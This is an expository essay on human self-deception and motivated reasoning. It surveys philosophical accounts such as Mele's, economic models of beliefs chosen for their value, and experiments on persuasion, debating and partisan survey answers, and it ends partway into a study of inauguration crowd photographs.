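On Mele's account, people can deceive themselves without ever believing the truth or intending to deceive themselves. In his example, Sam's wife Sally has started coming home late and finding excuses to go out, and a friend has seen her at a theatre with a Mr Jones. Sam reasons that if she were having an affair she would hide it, so being seen in public with Jones is a sign that she is innocent. He is wrong, but he never had to believe that she was unfaithful to reason like this. His wish only has to make "Sally is faithful" the idea he tests, because people tend to look for evidence that fits whatever they are testing.

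A person can also deceive herself through deliberate acts without intending to deceive herself. Mele imagines Beth, a girl whose father has died. She enjoys looking at photographs of the two of them playing, and turns her thoughts away from the many times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, falsely, that he loved her more than anyone else. She chose to look at the photographs for comfort, not to change her mind about him, so she had no plan to deceive herself that she could have noticed.

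This account is attractive mainly because it uses only processes for which psychologists already have evidence, including those in Kunda's theory. Its critics say it leaves out the conflict in cases like Ellen's. If she simply believes she is doing well, she should not feel dread when her teacher emails her.

Mele replies that a suspicion can explain the conflict. He counts a person as believing something if she gives it a probability of more than half, so Ellen can believe that she is passing and still think there is a 30 per cent chance that she is failing. That may be enough to make her afraid of the email. The philosopher Amélie Rorty invented a similar case, Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who denies that she has cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually affectionate letters. Mele says that a suspicion can explain her behaviour too, since a significant chance of dying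 is a good reason to write a will.

Mele later added two conditions to address such criticisms. The person must consciously believe there is a significant chance that she is wrong, and she must mistakenly think that she has reasoned well. But some critics still think that suspicion can't explain the deepest conflicts, in which everything a person does fits the truth except what she says. A bet could help to distinguish the two explanations. Ellen should accept an even bet that she will pass if she puts her chance of failing at 30 per cent, but refuse it if she believes that she is failing.

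The disagreement between Mele and his critics matters less for the idea of a retained model than for the static paradox. Ellen might tell everyone she is certain to pass, while privately giving herself a 70 per cent chance and avoiding her teacher because she could fail. Her private estimate is then more accurate than what she professes and guides some of her actions, so she has a retained model without having contradictory beliefs.

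Mele's critics also ask why wishes bias people only sometimes. He answers that it depends on how costly each possible mistake seems to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a particular chocolate and hopes that exploited farmers did not produce it. Suppose that giving up the chocolate for no reason would cost him 9 units of happiness, and eating exploitative chocolate unknowingly would cost him only 1. If he keeps his expected loss as low as possible, he should believe the worst only when its probability is above

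9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90 per cent.

If Josh takes a job with a fair-trade organisation, the second mistake would ruin his credibility, so its penalty also becomes 9 and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. He likes the chocolate as much as before, but he now needs much less evidence to accept bad news about it. The same reasoning can explain unwelcome beliefs. A jealous husband who dreads looking foolish may conclude on weak evidence that his wife is unfaithful.

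The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that people can be in exactly this position without deceiving themselves. He thinks an intention makes the difference, but this leads to the same difficulty, because he then has to explain why people form the intention on some occasions and not others.

### Opinions put together when asked

All these accounts assume that Ellen already has some attitude about whether she is passing, but she may not. Some survey researchers think that people often store relevant information in memory rather than finished opinions, and form an opinion only when asked, using whatever comes to mind.

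Suppose a woman supports the mayor, and a pollster asks her whether the town has gained or lost jobs under him. She has never worked it out. She remembers a new warehouse, a closed factory and two neighbours looking for work. Because the question is about the mayor, she thinks of the warehouse first and says that jobs have increased. A week later her nephew asks whether he should move to the town to find work. She thinks of the factory and the neighbours, and tells him not to. Her first answer is a *congenial inference*, a biased judgement that she formed on the spot from less biased stored information, rather than a belief she already held. A later section covers the survey evidence for this process.

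Ellen's store of information counts as a retained model if it guides what she does, as it does when she advises her nephew. This removes the static paradox, because she never holds two finished beliefs at once, and the dynamic paradox, because she never set out to fool herself. In a related account of "in-between believing", Schwitzgebel argues that some people neither fully believe a claim nor fully fail to believe it, because they are disposed to act as believers in some ways and not in others. On that view, it may be a mistake to ask what Ellen really believes about her grade.

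This explanation works less well for a person who keeps avoiding the same fact. The mayor's supporter has no reason to avoid the closed factory, because she hasn't drawn any conclusion from it. Ellen picks out the messages that matter and feels dread before she reads them, so she has probably worked out at least part of the answer.

### Voices and cold water

Two experiments have often served as proof that people can hold contradictory beliefs. In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) first set out what such a proof would need. A person must hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it.

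In the experiments, people heard recorded voices and said whether each was their own. Gur and Sackeim also measured electrical changes in the skin, which depend on sweating and tend to be larger when people hear themselves. Some people said that their own voice was not theirs, but their skin responded as if they had recognised it. Gur and Sackeim took the denial as a sign of one belief and the skin response as a sign of the other. To show a motive, they compared people who had experienced failure with those who had experienced success. As they had predicted, the failure group made more mistakes about their own voices and the success group made more about other people's.

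Mele doubts that the skin response shows a belief. The body may react to a familiar sound that is too faint or distorted for the person to identify, and in that case she holds only the mistaken belief. Douglas and Gibbins found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances, so the skin may register only that a voice is familiar. Someone can think that a voice is familiar and that it isn't hers without contradicting herself. Gur and Sackeim defended their interpretation, and Gibbins and Douglas replied in *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985) that the results do not require self-deception. The comparison between failure and success is evidence that motives affected people's answers, but a motive can produce a mistake without a second belief.

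Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, studied people who faked a medical test without admitting it. They asked 38 students to hold a forearm in very cold water until they could no longer bear it, once before exercise and once after. Between the two trials, the researchers told some students that people with healthy hearts can tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. Keeping an arm in cold water does nothing for the heart, and the result could be a sign of health only if the student did not change it on purpose.

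Many students shifted their tolerance in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, but most denied trying to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of these students believed they had not tried and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. They had to stay unaware of the second belief to enjoy the good news.

Mele accepts that the students tried to shift their tolerance and that most of the denials were sincere, but he thinks the second belief explains nothing. The students' wish for a healthy heart, and their belief that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one, are enough to explain what they did. He compares them with Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love but believes she is doing it only because she wants to be a lawyer. Ann's wish for love can affect her decision even if she doesn't know, at any level, that it does. The students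 may have deceived themselves in Mele's sense, since their wish for good news could also have led them to believe that they weren't trying.

Quattrone and Tversky suggest that this can happen because most people assume they cannot control their pain tolerance, so a student can easily think that she could not have changed hers on purpose. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, propose that this kind of self-deception depends on imprecision, which lets people treat something they are doing as something they merely observe. The moment when cold becomes unbearable is imprecise, so their proposal could apply here.

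Even on Quattrone and Tversky's interpretation, the hidden belief is about the student's own effort. She has no accurate information about her heart. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can misunderstand their own motives, as the stocking shoppers may have done, but it provides little evidence about whether someone can deny a fact about the world while keeping track of it. The voice experiment bears more directly on that question, because each person either had or had not heard her own voice.

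The biologist Robert Trivers used Gur and Sackeim's definition in a theory of why self-deception evolved. He argued that liars who are not conscious of lying avoid the shifty eyes, sweaty palms and croaky voices that give other liars away. Mele points out that an unconscious belief in the truth would not help a liar and might do harm. If the skin responses in the voice experiment did come from such a belief, then unconscious beliefs make people sweat too, and a liar would do better to believe only the lie.

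Mele does not say that contradictory beliefs are impossible. He ends by challenging readers to find convincing evidence of a self-deceiver who holds them, and neither experiment provides such evidence.

### What each account predicts

Most of these philosophers wanted to explain familiar cases, but their accounts also have implications for experiments. Suppose a friend offers Ellen $500 for correctly predicting her final grade, a researcher asks her which marks she remembers seeing, and someone watches what she does for a week. Van Leeuwen's account applies to her only if being good at biology is part of belonging to a group, such as a family of doctors.

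Several accounts predict that Ellen will become more accurate when money is at stake. As with the scientist facing a tenure decision, her improvement could mean that she already knew the answer or that she has only now thought hard about it. The speed of her answer might help distinguish the two, since working something out usually takes longer than admitting it.

| Account | When stakes rise | When memory is probed | When behaviour is observed |
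| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson: a boundary separates two beliefs | She predicts a pass unless the boundary gives way | She can't report the belief that she is failing, but indirect tests may reveal it | She avoids whatever would bring the two beliefs together |
| Audi: an unconscious true belief and a sincere avowal | She makes excuses not to bet, or bets on failing while insisting that she will pass | She has the bad marks in memory but does not readily bring them to mind | Her actions fit failing and her words fit passing |
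| Gendler: pretence | She stops pretending and predicts a fail | She remembers the bad marks once she stops pretending | She acts as if she were passing until this costs too much |
| Van Leeuwen: credence and factual belief | She predicts a fail, unless the bet itself becomes a test of loyalty | She remembers the marks accurately when she is away from the group | She acts like a good student with her family and like a failing one elsewhere |
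| Mele: biased treatment of evidence | She predicts a pass, or looks at the evidence more fairly and changes her mind | She remembers few bad marks, or remembers them as unfair | She hedges, as someone with a suspicion would |
| Opinions put together when asked | She searches her memory for longer and gives a more accurate answer | She can recall individual marks but no earlier conclusion about them | Her behaviour varies with what she has just been thinking about, and she does not consistently avoid the truth |

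## Models in which a belief is chosen for its value

Josh demands strong evidence before he gives up his favourite chocolate, because giving it up for no reason would be worse for him than eating it by mistake. Economists and some psychologists have built theories on this kind of calculation. In their models, an accurate belief is valuable because it leads to better decisions, but a belief can also bring other benefits, such as comfort, and people distort their beliefs when those benefits outweigh the harm from the resulting mistakes. The models differ on what the benefits are and on whether a person has to know the truth in order to distort it by the right amount.

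### What a false belief can be good for

Comfort is the most obvious benefit. People enjoy looking forward to good things and dread bad ones, so an optimist is happier until the result arrives. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, quoted in *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024), write that people who respond defensively to bad news are more comfortable for a while, but suffer for their mistakes on a later "day of reckoning". Some mistaken beliefs never lead to such a day. A voter who is wrong about the climate is barely harmed by her own mistake, because her vote is very unlikely to change the policy. The economist Botond Kőszegi studied the related pleasure of thinking well of oneself, which can lead people to avoid tasks that might show how able they are.

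Bénabou and Tirole also argue that confidence can help people to act. Suppose a thesis takes 6 units of effort now and is worth 20 units later if it succeeds, and a student has a 50 per cent chance of success. The expected benefit is 10, so she should do the work. But when she sits down at her desk, she counts future benefits at only half their value, and 5 units are not worth an effort of 6. If she thought her chance was 70 per cent, the benefit would feel like 7 and she would start writing. The false belief gets her to do what she would have chosen in advance, though it may also keep her working on a thesis she ought to abandon. Bénabou and Tirole assume that such beliefs last because people recall good news more readily than bad, an assumption tested in a later section.

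Trivers argued that self-deception is useful for its effect on other people, because liars are harder to catch if they believe their own lies. He later developed this theory with the psychologist William von Hippel. Rigoli explains in *Bayes or Pascal?* (2026) that people may also punish such a liar less if the truth comes out. These effects can't fully explain self-deception, because people also fool themselves when nobody is listening. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a forum post, gives the example of someone who has been playing a computer game all evening and decides at 10 pm that going to bed half an hour late is not that bad.

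The last proposed benefit is showing loyalty. The philosophers Eric Funkhouser and Dan Williams suggest that some beliefs work as signals to other people, and Williams discusses this as an explanation of political irrationality in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*. Accepting a group doctrine that looks absurd to outsiders can show commitment to the group, since the evidence alone would persuade nobody. But a member could get the same reward by only professing the doctrine, so a theory of this kind has to explain why she would also believe it, perhaps because fellow members would notice if she didn't. Rigoli mentions a rival theory in which people consciously decide which beliefs to report, so they need not distort their own view of the facts.

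### How much optimism is worthwhile

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, worked out how much optimism makes people happiest on average. They found that a small optimistic bias usually brings a real gain in happiness and makes people's outcomes only slightly worse.

Suppose a woman is ordering ice cream to sell at a festival, and the best order is 100 tubs. Each extra tub she expects to sell gives her 1 unit of pleasure while she waits for the day. But she also orders those extra tubs, and her loss from doing so, in the same units, is the square of their number divided by 20. Overestimating by one tub gains her 1 unit and loses her only 0.05, because tub 101 is almost as likely to sell as tub 100. Her best overestimate is 10 tubs, which gains her 10 units and loses her 5. At 20 tubs the gain and loss are equal, and beyond that she would have been better off with an accurate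 estimate.

On this theory, people should be at least slightly optimistic about anything they enjoy looking forward to. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, investors overestimate their returns and prefer assets with a small chance of a very large gain.

Brunnermeier, Gollier and Parker (2007) describe the best beliefs as those that maximise the *objective* expectation of well-being, which can be calculated only from the true probabilities. To calculate the best amount of optimism, the ice-cream seller would therefore have to know that the right order was 100 tubs. But a theory of which beliefs would serve people best need not describe how they arrive at them. The seller may have become a little optimistic through upbringing or years of trial and error, in which case she would have no accurate figure stored anywhere.

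Other models start with the accurate probabilities and change them. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), each possibility gets extra weight according to how pleasant it would be. Suppose the evidence gives a student a 20 per cent chance of passing an exam, and a pass gets three times the weight of a fail. Her distorted estimate is

(0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 43 per cent.

She still responds to evidence, but she always overestimates what she would like to be true.

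### Rigoli's two stages

Rigoli, a psychologist at City St George's, University of London, proposes that people choose their beliefs in a different way. He uses the word "belief" only for something conscious, namely accepting a hypothesis with some degree of confidence. In his model, two unconscious stages come before it:

1. The person's mind combines her earlier opinion with any new evidence, using Bayes' theorem, to give each hypothesis a probability.
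2. It then works out the expected value of accepting each hypothesis, allowing for the chance that it is false, and selects the one with the highest value. This becomes her conscious belief.

In his example, a person is deciding whether the climate is changing dramatically or whether the whole idea is a hoax. The first stage gives climate change a probability of only 0.2. Accepting it would be worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is

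10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6.

If accepting the hoax hypothesis is worth only 2, she will believe in climate change, even though a hoax came out four times as likely in the first stage. Her confidence is the difference between the two values, 1.6. So she can become more confident without new evidence, for example because her friends have begun to admire people who hold her view.

Rigoli does not say where the rival's value of 2 comes from, but accepting the rival might be worth 2.5 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Wrongly dismissing climate change would then lose her 10 units, and wrongly accepting it only half a unit. By the same calculation as for Josh's chocolate, she will believe in climate change whenever its probability is above 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10), or about 5 per cent.

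Her belief therefore depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Rigoli argues that the model does not predict simple optimism, because wanting something to be true is different from gaining by believing it. Suppose a bride thinks, at the first stage, that there is a 40 per cent chance of sun on her wedding day. Being right about the weather is worth 5 to her, being wrong is worth 2, and sunshine adds 4 whatever she believes.

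| What she believes | Value if sunny | Value if it rains | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It will be sunny | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| It will rain | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 | 5.4 |

She believes that it will rain. Without the extra 4 units for sunshine, the two expected values would be 3.2 and 3.8, and she would believe the same thing.

However, the bride will also have a more pleasant week if she expects sun, even if it then rains. If this comfort is worth 2 units, believing in sun becomes the better choice. Rigoli allows for such bonuses elsewhere, to explain why people are reluctant to change their minds. His model therefore does predict optimism if it includes the comfort that is central to Brunnermeier and Parker's model.

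Rigoli cites reviews that found mixed evidence for both optimism and pessimism, and argues that there is less evidence, but more consistent evidence, that beliefs depend on which mistake would be worse. In a 2009 study by Harris and colleagues, people read about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some are deadly, and estimated the chance that the child would pick a deadly one. They gave higher estimates when the father could put up a fence after hearing them than when he could do nothing. This fits the model, because underestimating the danger is a worse mistake when a warning could save the child. But the participants may have raised their estimates on purpose to make sure that the father built the fence, in which case the study measured what they would tell him rather than what they believed.

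The model also seems to let people believe anything if the reward is large enough. Rigoli considers this objection using the example of someone who would receive a billion dollars for believing that Vladimir Putin is president of the United States. He replies that there is an upper limit to how much people value any reward. That limit would help with Pascal's wager, his main comparison, in which believers receive infinite happiness only if God exists, because a capped value multiplied by a tiny probability is small. But the person in the example would receive the billion dollars whether or not the belief was true, and even a capped value would presumably be greater than the satisfaction of being right. The model needs something like Kunda's requirement that people find a plausible case for what they want to believe.

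### Whether the first answer survives

In Rigoli's model, people have an accurate, or at least unbiased, estimate before they form a biased belief. He writes that the head of an oil company might unconsciously acknowledge that climate change is plausible while consciously believing that it is unfounded. But he does not say what happens to the first estimate once the biased belief has formed.

Whether a person keeps her first estimate or replaces it with her conscious belief would affect how she responds to new evidence. Suppose her first estimate was a 20 per cent probability that the climate is changing, and her conscious belief amounts to 5 per cent. She then reads a report that is twice as likely to exist if the climate is changing as if it is not. The report should raise her probability to 33 per cent if she has kept the first estimate, but only to about 10 per cent if the conscious belief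 has replaced it. Rigoli describes the starting point for each new calculation as the person's opinion before the new information, which could mean either the first estimate or the conscious belief.

To count as a retained model, a stored estimate must also guide some of the person's predictions or actions. It might do so if being right became more valuable. In the example with a value of 3.6, an extra reward of more than about 2.7 units for a correct belief would make her switch to the more probable hypothesis and sincerely believe it. This is a clear prediction, but a person who had lost the first estimate could make the same switch by going back over the evidence.

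Error Management Theory explains how people could have biases like these without any accurate estimate. Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed that natural selection produced biases towards whichever mistake was less harmful to our ancestors. Because selection produced these biases over many generations, people who inherit them don't have to weigh the harms themselves.

### Actions as good news about oneself

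Mijović-Prelec and Prelec propose a model in which a person can say one thing while still holding a more accurate belief. They describe a doctoral student who had little to show for about six years' work but announced at a party that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and told her that she never would, she threw a glass of sherry in his face. His remark might not have made her so angry if she had been sure of finishing.

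Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish three levels of belief. Her *deep belief* guides what she does, including what she says, but she can't observe it directly. Her *stated belief* is what she says. Her *experienced belief* is what she infers about herself from having said it, and it determines how she feels. She can reassure herself by announcing that she will finish, because she may think that she would not have said so unless it were true. This is *self-signalling*, choosing an action partly because it would be good news about oneself. In the model, the value of an action is

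value of its results + λ × value of what it reveals about the person,

where λ is the weight she gives to the news. The students who kept their arms in cold water to show that they had healthy hearts are the standard example.

The reassurance works if she takes her own words at face value. If she understands why she said them, she will discount them, but she may keep saying them anyway. She would then learn nothing from saying "I will finish", but she would fully believe "I won't finish", so she says the first to avoid saying the second. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec call such statements ritualistic. The term fits the dragon's owner well, because she too keeps professing something she doesn't seem to expect.

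To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec asked 85 Princeton students to classify 100 Korean characters as more male-like or more female-like. None of the students was familiar with Korean characters. They earned two cents each time they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then went through the same characters in a new order, this time guessing "male" or "female" before each character appeared and classifying it afterwards. They earned two cents for each correct guess and two cents for each correct classification. A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the mistake or decide that the character looked male after all. Changing the classification could not make the guess correct, and would probably cost her the two cents for classifying correctly.

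Three students in one group could also win $40 for the most accurate classifications, and three in another could win $40 for the most accurate guesses.

| What the $40 rewarded | Trials where the classification changed to match the guess | Trials where it changed away from the guess | Students with a statistically significant bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifications | 18.3% | 11.7% | 53% |
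| Guesses | 23.4% | 8.6% | 73% |

If students are only unsure, they should change their minds as often towards their guesses as away from them. In both groups they changed more often to match their guesses, and this imbalance was larger when good guesses could win the $40. A guess might also make people look for features that fit it, whatever they wanted, but this alone would not explain why the bonus mattered. However, the bonus for classifications could have reduced the bias by making that group more careful, so part of the difference between the groups may come from a stronger wish to be accurate.

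The students with a moderate bias became more confident after confirming a guess. Those with the strongest bias did not, although they quickly confirmed about three-quarters of their guesses. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that these students realised that nobody could guess so well by chance, and were making the ritualistic kind of statement. They may instead have grown bored and pressed the same key twice. They were the most accurate group at the start, so they were not careless then, but their accuracy fell from 66 to 63 per cent. The experiment did not measure their awareness directly.

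In another experiment, people seem to have believed good news that they had produced themselves. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* reports that people who had the answers to a first test overestimated their scores on a second test, even though they could check that it came without answers. They overestimated their third scores too, but after these two disappointing results, their predictions for the fourth test were realistic. A control group without the answers made no such errors.

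In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011) use self-signalling to criticise von Hippel and Trivers. They argue that people want to see themselves as moral, and so have a reason to deceive themselves even if it doesn't help them deceive others. They also point out that a self-deceiver may not believe her own words, which would put her in much the same position as an ordinary liar.

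### Whether believing helps to persuade

The persuasion theory predicts that people will become more confident when they expect to have to convince someone. To test this, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people an intelligence test and divided them into groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and could earn more by answering honestly.

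Half of the participants were in the top two, so the average estimate should have been 50 per cent. It was 57.8 per cent among those who knew nothing about the interviews and 62.0 per cent among those who were preparing to persuade. This difference was no longer statistically significant without one participant who had put their chance at 5 per cent. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, with averages of 54.4 and 60.8 per cent respectively.

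Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether the extra confidence made contestants more persuasive. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a coloured ball that indicated whether they were in the top two. The ball was wrong a quarter of the time, so some contestants became more or less confident by chance. In the interviews, they could say only one sentence, stating how likely they were to be in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about a third of a point, partly because contestants named higher numbers and partly because of their manner. At that rate, the extra confidence of those preparing to persuade would have raised the estimates by only one or two points.

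Training the interviewers to spot lies should have made sincerity more valuable, but random assignment failed, which made that part of the experiment very hard to interpret. Other evidence is mixed. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance and looked for flattering feedback, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. Burro and Castagnetti (2024), in *The ego is no fool*, reported that people did not form motivated beliefs in strategic interactions.

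### Betting on the other side's facts

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studies how arguing affects belief, using a survey of 473 debaters at four international tournaments. The organisers assign sides at random and give everyone 15 minutes to prepare. Random assignment matters because people who choose which side to argue usually believe in it already. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK, which, if true, would help the side in favour of the motion. They also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the *other* debates on the same motion, whose results did not depend on their own skill.

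Accurate estimates gave the debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize. At the start of each tournament, before the debaters knew their sides, the two sides held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes' preparation, they differed by 7.2 percentage points on the facts and 5.9 points on the other debates, each leaning towards its own side. After an hour of listening to their opponents, they still differed by 5.1 points on the facts and, at the two online tournaments where the researchers asked again, by 7.9 points on the other debates. The debaters could list more of the other side's arguments than before, so they had not ignored it.

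Arguing an assigned side changed what people would bet on. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The gap on the facts stayed about the same, and the gap on the other debates shrank by 4 points, which could be due to chance.

But the larger prize was a weaker test than it sounds. A debater's chance of winning was 1 minus the square of the difference between her estimate and the truth, which counted as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. If she privately thinks a statement has a 60 per cent chance of being true but reports 67, she lowers her chance of winning, by her own reckoning, by 0.07 × 0.07, or about half a percentage point. With a €50 prize, that costs her about 25 cents on average. As Brunnermeier and Parker would predict, a small distortion costs little, so a debater who had kept a more accurate estimate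 would have had little reason to report it.

The best evidence that the debaters' own estimates had changed comes from the end of the online tournaments, when the researchers repeated factual questions that the debaters had answered before they knew their sides. The gap between the two sides' answers was still about 80 per cent as large as it had been immediately after the debates. By then the debaters had no debate left to win on those motions, and any who wanted to appear consistent would have repeated their first answers.

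The debaters may have changed their minds without wanting to believe anything. While preparing, they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they may have failed to allow for this when they judged the facts. However, the researchers estimated that this imbalance accounted for only 14 per cent of the gap on factual questions and 44 per cent of the gap on other debates. Debaters whose beliefs happened to favour their assigned side also got slightly higher scores, but the evidence for this was weak. Schwardmann and colleagues could not tell whether people persuade themselves in order to persuade others or as a by-product of preparing a case.

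The debaters' original estimates were probably easy to change, since few people know what a European survey found about the Schengen area, yet the estimates moved by only a few points. Dana knows that the bill in her bag is a twenty, so preparing a speech for 15 minutes arguing otherwise probably wouldn't make her bet that it is a one.

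## What people say when accuracy is rewarded

If the newspaper seller suspects that Dana is hiding a twenty, he could offer her $5 to say correctly what is in her bag. Political scientists have tried something similar with partisans. In American surveys, supporters of the president's party report a healthier economy than its opponents do, and the pattern reverses when the other party takes the presidency. If partisans know that the economy is better or worse than they say, paying them for correct answers should bring the two sides' answers closer together. If they believe what they say, payment should make little difference.

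Researchers are looking for *expressive responding*, in which people give survey answers that are more partisan than their underlying perceptions, whether or not they are lying.

### The first experiments with payment

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, modelled what a person gains from a survey answer. She likes to say what she thinks is true, she likes to make her party look good, and she likes money. If there are two possible answers, she gives the one that flatters her party when

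c ≥ (1 + I) × (1 − 2p),

where p is the probability she gives to that answer, c is what cheering for her party is worth to her, and I is the payment for being correct. The unit is the value she puts on saying something she is certain is true.

Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan, a Republican, and that cheering is worth 0.5 to her. Without payment the right-hand side is 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so she says inflation rose. A payment worth 1 doubles it to 0.8, and she admits inflation fell. But if she thinks the chance is 45 per cent, the same payment raises the right-hand side only from 0.1 to 0.2. She still says inflation rose, because the other answer is almost as likely to be wrong. So Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for answering "don't know", to give those who were unsure a reason to stop cheering.

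In two experiments by Bullock and colleagues, paying people for correct answers shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by about 55 and 60 per cent. Paying for "don't know" answers as well shrank it by about 80 per cent. The researchers concluded that partisan differences in factual beliefs may be "more illusory than real".

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, reached a similar conclusion from questions about the economy. They measured bias as the rate of mistakes that suited a person's party minus the rate of mistakes that did not. In their first survey, paying people for correct answers reduced bias from 12.9 to 8.1 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. In their second, payment reduced it from 9.9 points to 3.8, and asking people to be accurate reduced it to 3.4. But neither had any effect on people whose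 questions mentioned that George W. Bush was president at the time.

The philosopher Hannon, in *Disagreement or Badmouthing?*, uses these results to argue that much political disagreement about facts is not genuine. On this view, when surveys seem to show that the public is misinformed, respondents are often "misinforming us" about what they believe.

*Expressive Survey Responding*, a critical review of this research by Malka and Adelman (2022), points out that paying for correct answers in Bullock and colleagues' experiments did not make people more accurate, but only made the two parties' answers more alike. Suppose the true figure is 12, Democrats say 2 and Republicans say 10. If payment moves both answers to 6, the gap disappears but the average error stays the same. This result does not fit this picture well, because people with a retained model should move towards the truth when they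 are paid for accuracy, and convergence alone doesn't show that they did.

### Why later estimates are smaller

Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, reanalysed 44 American studies with a total of about 71,000 respondents for the American Political Science Review. On average, the methods these studies used to reduce expressive responding shrank the partisan gap by only a quarter. The table gives each gap as a percentage of the length of the answer scale.

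| Experiment | Gap without treatment | Gap with treatment | Points removed | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullock and colleagues, first experiment | 11.8 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, second experiment | 14.5 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 60% |
| The same, with "don't know" also paid | 14.5 | 2.8 | 11.7 | 81% |
| Average of the 44 studies | about 19 | about 14 | about 5 | about 25% |

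The first and last rows differ much less in points than in percentages. Payment removed 6.5 points from a small gap in the study by Bullock and colleagues, and about 5 points from a larger gap in the average study. The early questions were mostly about things few people argue over, such as how much the government spends on servicing its debt. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar later asked about more bitterly disputed subjects, such as climate change and illegal voting, where the gaps were mostly between 30 and 50 points and payment reduced them by about a third.

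The average also includes weaker methods than payment. Some researchers only asked people to be honest, and others first let people state the opinion they seemed eager to express. Each of these methods narrowed the gap by about 2 points on average. Payment narrowed it by about 6 points, or roughly a third, which is still much less than in the early results.

Bullock and colleagues' averages cover only the questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans disagreed. Some of those disagreements were probably inflated by chance and would have been smaller in another group of people, paid or unpaid.

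The 80 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because close to half of the people who could earn money for "don't know" chose it, and the researchers placed them in the middle of the scale, where they add nothing to the gap. Suppose nobody is lying, but half of each party's supporters are guessing and trust their own side when they guess. If payment persuades all the guessers to say "don't know", the gap halves, although no one has revealed a hidden belief. The result does show that many people who give partisan answers know they are unsure.

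Even when people are not paid for accuracy, the gaps between Democrats' and Republicans' answers are modest compared with how much the parties agree. Across 242 questions in the 44 studies, the two parties' average answers had a correlation of 0.81, and the treatments raised it to 0.86.

### Lying, thinking again and guessing what the researcher wants

It is hard to tell why someone changes an answer for money. The mayor's supporter described earlier told a pollster that the town had gained jobs. Suppose the pollster then offers her $2 for the correct answer, and she says that the town has lost jobs. She may have known this all along and deliberately misreported it to cheer for the mayor. Her first answer may instead have been a congenial inference, and the money may have made her think longer and remember the closed factory. Or she may still believe that the town has gained jobs, but expect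 the pollster to count some official figure as correct.

If a respondent changes her answer when accuracy is rewarded, deliberate misreporting is the only explanation that requires her to have known the answer when she first spoke. If her new answer is a guess at what the pollster thinks, it shows what she thinks other people believe rather than what she believes herself.

The philosophers Neil Levy and Robert Ross raised this last possibility, that people who reject a mainstream view often know what it is and can pretend to hold it for a reward. Hannon replies that most of the early questions, such as whether unemployment had gone up or down, had no obvious mainstream answer. This is a reasonable defence of those experiments, but it doesn't cover paying people for agreeing that scientists have reached a consensus on global warming. Hannon also thinks that payment can fail to reveal insincerity,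 because turning down money shows loyalty even more strongly.

Some experiments try to separate misreporting from reasoning towards a preferred answer. Peterson and Iyengar let people choose which sources to consult before they answered. People paid for accuracy did not choose less partisan sources, as they should have if payment works by making people reason more fairly. This suggests that some unpaid respondents had been misreporting, although payment might also have made people reason more fairly about the same sources.

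Graham also found that the treatments in the 44 studies did not have their largest effects on strong partisans or more educated people. They reduced the gap by 17 per cent among people who only leaned towards a party, 27 per cent among weak partisans and 21 per cent among strong ones. Both explanations would lead us to expect larger effects in these groups. Strong partisans should enjoy cheering for their party more and be more prone to biased inference, and educated people should be better at both because they know which answers help their side. The result therefore doesn't favour either explanation, and researchers may be missing part of the cause.

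*How We Do Things with Surveys* suggests that the trouble starts with treating surveys as measuring devices. The paper compares them to conversations, in which people do many things besides report their beliefs. A partisan may give a false answer to show loyalty, or because he thinks the researcher is trying to trap him. If so, a wrong answer to a factual question may serve his purpose without reflecting what he believes.

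### Two photographs

The best evidence of deliberate misreporting comes from a question that people could answer by looking. After Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that it had drawn the largest audience ever. Within days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 Americans for *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (2017), using unlabelled photographs of Trump's crowd and Barack Obama's obviously larger crowd in 2009.

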